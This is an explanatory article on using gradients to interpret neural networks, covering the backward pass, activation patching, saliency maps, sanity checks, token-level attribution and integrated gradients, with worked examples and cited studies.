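# Using gradients to interpret neural networks: which simple methods work and what intermediate gradients can add

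## What a gradient says about a network's computation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the function turns inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can look at every number it computes, but it is rarely obvious how any one of them affects the result. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for the branch that examines a network's internal values and weights as well as its inputs and outputs.

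A gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one output number with respect to the network's inputs, weights, or activations, which are the values the network computes between input and output. Each derivative is a rate of change. If one activation rose by a tiny amount while the others in its layer stayed fixed, the output would change by that amount times the derivative. Gradients are exact, and computing them for every part of the network at once takes little compute. It is less clear whether they show what a given part did to produce the output, which is what people usually want to know.

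### The chain rule and the backward pass

A network is a chain of functions. The first layer turns the input x into a list of activations, the second turns that list into another, and so on up to the output. A three-layer network therefore computes f3(f2(f1(x))).

A gradient is computed for a single number, but most networks output many. An image classifier gives one score per class. A language model gives one score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. We therefore have to choose a number first, such as the score for "cat" or the logit for one name minus the logit for another. The gradient depends on this choice. For example, a part of the network that raises every score equally has no influence on the difference between two of them.

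The chain rule connects this number, y, to everything before it. Suppose that an activation a affects y only through the activations b1, b2 and so on in the next layer. Then

∂y/∂a = Σᵢ (∂y/∂bᵢ) · (∂bᵢ/∂a)

The gradient of y with respect to a is found by multiplying the slopes along each route from a to y, then adding up the results. The backward pass applies this rule starting from the output. It begins with the slope of y with respect to itself, which is 1, and steps back one layer at a time, combining the gradient it already has with the local slopes of the layer it is crossing. On its way to the input, it must compute the gradients of y with respect to the activations of every layer it passes, which are called the intermediate gradients. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) uses the older term "adjoint" and defines it as the sensitivity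 of the output to a change in an intermediate variable.

Calculating a gradient backward takes far less work than nudging each number in turn and rerunning the function, which requires at least one extra run per number. According to Baydin and colleagues, a backward calculation takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, always below 6 and typically 2 to 3, however many inputs there are. *DiffSharp* (2015), which describes a software library for derivatives, calls this bound the "cheap gradient principle". On a physics formula with 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that the nudging method took about 29 times as long as one evaluation, and the backward method about 2 times as long. For neural networks, the usual rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. It also takes memory, because the local slopes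 depend on activations that the computer has to store from the forward pass.

Training uses the same procedure to compute the gradient of an error with respect to the weights. This produces intermediate gradients as a by-product, which training software normally discards after use. To interpret a network, a researcher replaces the error with the output to be explained and keeps the intermediate gradients.

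### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden activations and one output:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The relu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input x = (2, 1), the forward pass gives h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 5.

The backward pass starts at the last line of the network, which gives the intermediate gradients, 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. Both relus are in their positive range, where their slope is 1. The input x1 enters both sums with a plus sign, so its gradient is 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1. The input x2 enters the second sum with a minus sign, so its gradient is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.01 moves y from 5 to 5.03, which matches this gradient of 3.

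Multiplying each input by its gradient is a simple way to turn these rates into a score for how much each input mattered. An equally simple alternative is to set one input to zero and run the network again to see how much the output changes.

| Quantity | Value | Gradient of y | Gradient times value | Fall in y when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
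| h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (y rises to 6) |

x2 matters three times as much as x1 when measured by the gradient alone. The ratio is 3 to 2 for gradient times input, and the two inputs matter equally when measured by deletion. All three results are calculated correctly, but the columns measure different things, and a good deal of confusion about gradient methods comes from mistaking one measure for another.

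The gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how fast y would change for a tiny change in x1 from the current input. The value 1 is the correct local sensitivity, whether or not x1 does anything else of interest.

An input's contribution to the output is the share of the output assigned to it. In this example, the output is 5, and gradient times input splits it exactly, 2 + 3 = 5, because the layers have no biases (added constants). Most real networks have biases, so their gradient-times-input products need not sum to the output.

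The effect of removing an input is the change in y when that input is set to zero. For x1, the gradient predicts this effect incorrectly because the slope changes as x1 falls. As x1 falls from 2 to 1, y falls at a rate of 1. At x1 = 1 the second relu switches off and h2 stays at zero, so y falls at a rate of 2 as x1 falls from 1 to 0. The total drop is 1 + 2 = 3, whereas the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of 2. For x2, the prediction is exact because no relu switches as x2 falls from 1 to 0. Errors can be larger when a function is locally flat, which is called saturation, because the gradient is then near zero even for a quantity whose removal would change the output a lot.

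The effect of removing one thing depends on what else is present, so removal effects need not add up to the output. Deleting x1 lowers y by 3, and so does deleting x2, but deleting both lowers y by 5, to zero, because once x1 is gone, deleting x2 lowers y by only 2. A method that forces the effects to add up to the output has to choose how to divide the shared part.

The two scores agree in the rows for h1 and h2. This is because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so its gradient with respect to each is constant. The problem with x1 therefore came from the relus between x1 and y, not from multiplying by a gradient itself.

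### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant architecture for language models, ChatGPT and Claude included, and most current work on internal gradients concerns it. A transformer splits a text into tokens and starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers act on them in turn. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers pass information to one another through it. After layer ℓ it equals

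h_ℓ = h_0 + Σₖ₌₁..ℓ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks so far. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as close to a fixed scaling for any one input.)

The slope of this sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so the gradient of y with respect to a block's output is the same as the gradient with respect to the residual stream at the point where that output joins it. The same vector of intermediate gradients therefore applies to the output of every attention head in a layer.

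Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, a query, a key and a value, using a different weight matrix for each. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies a softmax. The resulting attention weights, between 0 and 1, set the proportions in which the head mixes the value vectors. A final matrix maps the mix back to the residual stream's width, and the head adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what it moves, which depends on the values, so it makes sense to ask about a head's query and its value separately.

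A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block acts on each position separately and computes W2·σ(W1·h + b1) + b2, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The entries of σ(W1·h + b1) are the neurons. A typical block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no evident relation to each other. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Barez and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis and point out that neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition.

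Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that someone trains on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zₘ·dₘ

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty λ·Σzᵢ, which keeps most of the zᵢ at zero. Each direction with its coefficient is a feature, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is largest. Penalising the number of active features would be preferable, but the derivative of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot use it. The penalty on size tends to make coefficients too small even where a feature is plainly present.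 Features can also duplicate one another, or a specific feature can replace a general one in cases where the general one also applies. Features are therefore a useful but approximate vocabulary for describing what a layer holds, and there is no guarantee that the network itself uses them.

By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is the dot product of dᵢ with the gradient of y with respect to h. So even a dictionary with a hundred thousand features adds little computation to a backward pass. Anything that can be scored this way is called a component. Components include heads, MLP blocks, neurons, features and edges (the connections from one component's output to another's input).

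### Activation patching

In the small network, "removal" meant setting a number to zero. That is a questionable choice inside a transformer, where a head always outputs some vector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and they consider replacing an activation with its average over a dataset only slightly more principled. Either replacement can also put the network in a state that no real text would produce, so a drop in performance may only show that the network has broken down in some general way. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to take the replacement from a run on a second, closely related prompt.

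Such prompts form a counterfactual pair: they differ in one detail, and the detail changes the right answer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair for GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of the GPT-2 family. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has Mary giving the bag, so the answer is "John". Activation patching then takes three runs:

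1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

To measure the change, Nanda uses the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Much of what the model does on these sentences, such as recognising English or working out that a name should come next, favours both names about equally and cancels in the subtraction. A fixed bias towards "John", the more common token, does not cancel. Nanda finds that it raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", when the total logit difference is about 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results removes this bias.

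Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a patch can raise the score without carrying any information about the right name. If the logit difference is +3 on one prompt and −3 on the other, any patch that removes the model's preference brings the difference to 0 and scores one half.

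Nanda patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the patches that restored the answer "Mary" were all at the second mention of a name, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment showed where the model holds the information about who is giving the bag and at which layers that information moves. It gave no evidence about how the model predicts that the next word is a name, because the next word should be a name in both prompts.

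The small network shows how strict this restriction is. Changing the input from (2, 1) to the counterfactual (1, 2) leaves h1 at 3, lowers h2 from 1 to 0, and raises y from 5 to 6. Patching h2 reproduces the whole change and patching h1 does nothing, although y comes almost entirely from h1. Patching measures how much a component contributes to the change in output between two inputs, so a component that matters equally on both scores zero.

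Researchers nonetheless judge gradient scores against interventions of this sort, because a patch runs the real network with the change made. Its result therefore includes the effect of every ReLU that switches and every softmax output that shifts. A score that multiplies a gradient by a change estimates the result of that run from the slope at one point, so if the two differ, the score is wrong about the effect of the swap.

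Activation patching results depend partly on the direction of the swap. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer, whereas copying corrupted activations into the clean run finds components that are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that needs both A and B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone ruins the result. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either alone does no harm. GPT-2 Small contains an arrangement of this second kind. When researchers disable one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had been mostly inactive take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which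 would make the disabled head look less than a third as important as it was.

Patching results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name for a similar one with adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, which is also common practice. In a test of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On sentences of the John and Mary type, noise made one early head look harmful, though previous work had found it helpful. They offer tentative evidence that noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs it can handle. They recommend swaps, and logit difference as the measure, partly because a measure based on the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer. So a gradient method that scores badly against one version of patching might do better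 against another, and a comparison means little unless it specifies which version it used.

The other drawback is the amount of computation, because each component needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda compares this with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the same effects. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about four forward passes' worth of computation, or 30,000 times less. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch each head at all positions together and then test separate positions only for the heads that matter. But heads are among the coarser things one might test. The same model has about 307,000 neurons, which would take some 31 million passes for the same prompt, and about 705,000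 pairs of heads in which one head's output could feed into the other. These pass counts are for one prompt pair, on a model that is small by today's standards.

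## Gradients at the input: saliency maps and gradient times input

The oldest gradient explanations score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. They are attractive because they need only one forward pass and one backward pass, and the scores for an image form a map that is easy to view. But these maps are hard to judge, because one that highlights the dog in a photo of a dog looks right whether or not it reflects what the network did.

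### The raw gradient

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability with respect to the input. For a given class, a positive entry means that a small increase in that input would make the class more probable, and the size of the entry gives the rate. They tested this on measurements of 150 iris flowers, using a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The classifier compared each flower with its nearest neighbours and had no gradient of its own, so they differentiated a smooth approximation to it. Petal length and width mattered most, but in opposite directions for the two other species, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole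 dataset would not show this difference. One weakness, which they point out, is that the explanation shrinks to zero where the probability is flat.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to a deep image classifier with 1,000 classes. They differentiated the class's logit, which they call the class score, instead of its probability. The procedure has three steps:

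1. Run the image through the network and pick a class c, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Run a backward pass from the score S_c to get its derivative with respect to every red, green and blue value in the image.
3. Drop the signs and give each pixel the largest of its three values.

The result is a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues justify it with a linear approximation of the score near the image I₀,

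S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

where w is the gradient at I₀. If the network really were linear, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. In a deep network, w describes only images very close to I₀. And because the third step drops the signs, a bright pixel may count for the class or against it.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. The brightest 5% of pixels in a map served as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's, and a standard segmentation algorithm assigned the remaining pixels to one or the other. In a public competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network whose training labels gave no object positions. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but this test doesn't establish that the bright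 pixels produced the score.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside et al., 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

In images where zero encodes black, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and adds that the multiplication can copy edges from the image into the map even where the gradient has none. Some of the sharpness that makes these maps look better than raw gradients therefore comes from the photo itself.

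Multiplying by the input also doesn't help where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. The negative examples contained only one, so a positive answer required both. Gradient times input missed GATA in the example they show. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each activation with its value on a reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) developed DeepLIFT further in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

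SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, which is that raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. They therefore average the map over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

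*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. Fifty copies require 50 backward passes, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map.

The average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the class score. This may well be more useful than the slope at one point, but Smilkov and colleagues judged it by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. They concede that the scattered pixels in a raw map might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing hides accurate detail. The noisy copies can also have pixel values outside the valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a separate source of noise, with a share as high as 12.6%.

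### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, the ordinary chain rule lets the gradient through if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients arriving from the layer above. This is meant to keep only evidence in favour of the output, and it produces very sharp maps.

The small network from the previous section, y = 2·h1 − h2 with h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 − x2), shows the effect of deleting negative gradients. At the input (2, 1), the true gradient is 1 for x1 and 3 for x2. The gradient arriving at h2 is −1, so guided backpropagation deletes it, and both inputs score 2. If the output is changed to y = 2·h1 − 5·h2, the true gradient becomes −3 for x1 and 7 for x2, so raising x1 now lowers the output. The guided scores are still 2 and 2, because the size of a weight has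 no effect on them when the method deletes the gradient passed back through it.

Grad-CAM leaves the chain rule alone but stops the backward pass early, so it is already a use of intermediate gradients. It applies to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the method in three steps, usually applied to the last convolutional layer:

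1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in every feature map.
2. Average the gradient over each feature map, which gives one weight αₖ per map Aᵏ.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ).

Grad-CAM is gradient times activation, except that all positions in a feature map share one average gradient. The averaging removes a lot of noise, but it also loses information if a filter's response supports the class in one part of the image and counts against it in another, because the two gradients cancel. The heatmap is coarse because late layers have far fewer positions than the image has pixels. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, restores the fine detail by multiplying the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map.

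### Randomising the weights and the labels

Researchers had many methods but no agreed way to choose between them, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

For the weight test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ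 from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed after every weight was randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained network.

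Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, both gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomisation changed the gradient but not the image, and the image's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black. Anyone who looked only at the pictures could easily mistake a random network's map for an explanation.

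Two replies argue that the tests prove less than this suggests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, just as a trained one does, and correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. In one of the tasks they built to avoid this problem, each picture combined an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. After training, raw gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso alone, whereas the maps for an untrained network covered both objects. So guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, as it does in the small network above, where changing the weight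 of h1 would have changed the scores. However, the evidence consists of example maps rather than quantitative measurements.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement. A map of random noise scores excellently on the weight test, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients in ReLU networks are rather noisy, so their good results may partly reflect noise. Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. The lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image, and in a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each block, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

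They compared the methods on an occlusion test as well, in which they replaced patches of the image with blurred copies and checked whether the prediction changed most where the map had its highest scores. Guided backpropagation beat raw gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients by a wide margin. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, another method with its own backward rules. (Several of the paper's authors helped to invent that method, so they are not disinterested.)

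The weight test is best used to rule methods out for particular uses. Binder and colleagues' point about surviving lower layers does not apply once every weight is random, and a map that still looks the same then is of little use for debugging the weights. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because noise passes too. The occlusion result does not fully vindicate guided backpropagation, since any map that reliably outlines the object might do well when classification depends on the object. Researchers still use the test, for example on vision transformers in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

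### From an embedding to one score per token

For text, the backward pass ends at each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, and gives one derivative for each entry. To highlight words, we combine these derivatives into one score per token. The two common choices are the norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the entries.

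The two can rank tokens in opposite orders, as a made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings shows:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 3.16 | 0 |
| B | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 2 |

The gradient norm is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding moves a small distance in the most effective direction. The dot product estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. For token A, shrinking the embedding moves it at right angles to the gradient, so it has no first-order effect, although replacing A with a different word might change the output a great deal. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports the prediction. The dot product has a sign, but it depends on a comparison with the zero vector, which is not the embedding of any word.

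Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found such a disagreement in a film review. The word "eastwood" scored highest in the sentence by the norm and lowest by the dot product. To find out which method was right, they planted cues in texts so that they would already know what the model relied on.

They used three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), much longer film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added 20% more examples, containing artificial tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token did so only if a certain second token was also present. In the version that was hardest to spot, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. Models trained on this mixture scored at least 99.7% on texts whose labels followed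 the planted rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have used the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, which is the share of planted tokens among the one or two tokens that a method ranks highest. They tested BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The ranges below cover the three datasets:

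| Model and score | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

LIME, which doesn't use gradients, masks random words, here in 3,000 different ways, and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On BERT, the gradient norm did as well as LIME or better with about a thousandth of the computation. The dot product did poorly on BERT, but on the LSTM it was perfect for single tokens and mostly better than the norm for pairs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections. This might explain why the norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM, but it doesn't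 explain why the dot product does so badly on BERT. Perhaps a zero embedding is the wrong comparison for a rule in which swapping one token for another flips the label.

Reducing the gradient vector to one number by averaging its entries can work even worse, because positive and negative entries cancel. The precision of this method on BERT was between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used averages, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

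This is stronger evidence than a deletion test because the right answer is known. But its scope is narrow, since each figure comes from one training run, the planted tokens are unlike ordinary words, and the models are small two-label classifiers. The results support using the norm to look for suspicious words in a BERT-like classifier. They give little reason to expect the same ranking of methods in other architectures, because the ranking reversed between BERT and the LSTM.

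### Adding the same function to every logit

An exact gradient can still mislead if it is the gradient of the wrong output quantity, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit fᵢ(x) of a classifier leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

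Suppose a classifier has the logits f₁ = 2·x1 for "cat" and f₂ = x2 for "dog", and x3 is a pixel in the background. Adding 100·x3 to both logits doesn't change any prediction, but a saliency map for the "cat" logit then shows x3 as fifty times more important than x1.

With two classes, it is easy to see how to avoid this. The probability of "cat" is

p₁ = exp(f₁) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₁ − f₂)))

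so it depends on the logits only through their difference. In the example, f₁ − f₂ is 2·x1 − x2 both before and after the change, and x3 correctly scores zero. The logit difference contains everything the network uses to decide between the classes and nothing that it shares between them.

The gradient of the probability, which Baehrens and colleagues used, is equally safe because it equals p₁(1 − p₁) times the gradient of the logit difference, so both rank the inputs in the same order. The extra factor is inconvenient because it makes the gradient tiny when the prediction is confident. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is about 0.01. The classifiers of Bastings and colleagues computed a probability from a single logit, which works like a logit difference. That would explain why it hardly mattered whether they differentiated the logit or the probability.

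With more than two classes, the difference between any two logits is still unaffected by g, but explaining it accounts only for the choice between those two classes. To account for all classes, Shrikumar and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that the average over all classes be subtracted from the weights that lead into the softmax. This amounts to explaining how far one logit is above the mean.

Neither remedy makes gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. If the same ripple were added to a single logit, the logit difference would contain it too.

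A network could have a large arbitrary g, but it does not follow that training produces such networks. The raw gradients of ordinary networks do tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that this is because a class logit also tracks how typical an image is of its class, which has more to do with the images than with the network's decision. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos, with penalties that strengthened or weakened the logit's tendency to track typicality. They then removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Gradients from the strengthened versions identified the unimportant pixels of the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This is a problem for saliency maps, because a map taken from a different network cannot describe this one's weights.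 At least part of what makes a map score well seems to be general knowledge of what objects look like.

### Language models and long answers

Input gradients apply to current language models without modification. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how little computation they need as their main advantage. It lists the need for access to the weights as a main limitation, since outsiders can't use them on models they can reach only through a company's servers. The logit-shift argument also applies to language models, because they too end in a softmax. It is therefore better to differentiate the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" than the logit for "Mary" alone.

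Gradient times input remains a standard method to compare against. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among five existing methods in a comparison on six models. But the comparison uses only seven prompts, which is a small sample for ranking methods. One of its tests also removes tokens in order of their scores, which, like setting an activation to zero, can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. For models that generate text, there is not yet evidence as convincing as the planted-shortcut tests on BERT.

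Long answers are harder to attribute than a classifier's single output, because a chat model may write hundreds of tokens, each with its own gradient with respect to everything before it. Running a backward pass for each token gives a large table of scores. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens requires only a single pass, but lets opposite effects cancel. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up during generation and that the distribution of scores varies substantially between methods.

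The gradient also misses the effect a prompt has on the answer by changing which tokens the model writes first. Once the model writes a token, that token becomes part of its input, and the backward pass treats it as fixed. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the model first writes "3 × 4 = 12" and later answers "12". The gradient of the final answer may be concentrated on the "12" in the working. The 3 and the 4 in the prompt determined that working, but the gradient doesn't include this influence because the derivative does not pass through the choice of a token.

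*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) fills the gap by scoring each part of the answer against the parts before it, then passing credit back along the chain to the prompt. To test the scores, the researchers deleted sentences in score order and tracked how fast the probability of the original answer fell. On 500 examples from two question-answering datasets, using 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the chained scores beat the unchained ones in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, where the working matters more, the average gain was 16%. Chaining improved all five scoring methods tested, so for reasoning models, the choice of method may matter less than whether it traces the answer back through the intermediate steps.

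## Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient can be zero for an input that the output depends on. The function

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although f would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. The function is saturated at this point, so a small change of input has no effect where a large one would. Saturation is common in neural networks. Every inactive ReLU is flat, and a softmax is nearly flat once one option has almost all the probability.

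*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over points between the input and a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of whatever we want to explain.

### From a slope to a change in output

Let x′ be the baseline and x the input. The point a fraction α of the way along the straight line between them is x′ + α(x − x′). When α grows by a tiny amount dα, input i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·dα, and this movement changes the output F by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(∂F/∂xᵢ)·dα. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the score for input i:

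IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so integrated gradients is gradient times input with the average gradient in place of the local one. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, so the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the increase in f from the baseline to the input.

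A computer has to replace the integral with a sum. Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, works through this same function and breaks the calculation into steps:

1. Choose m evenly spaced values of α.
2. Compute the point on the line for each value.
3. Compute the gradient at each point.
4. Average the gradients.
5. Multiply the average by the difference between input and baseline.

The usual formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With 10 steps, the points are 0.2, 0.4, …, 2. Most software assigns a gradient of 0 to the kink at x = 1, so the gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the rest, which gives a score of 2 · 4/10 = 0.8. With 30 steps, 14 points have a gradient of 1 and the score is about 0.93. Evaluating the gradient in the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with 10 steps, because five of the ten points have a gradient of 1.

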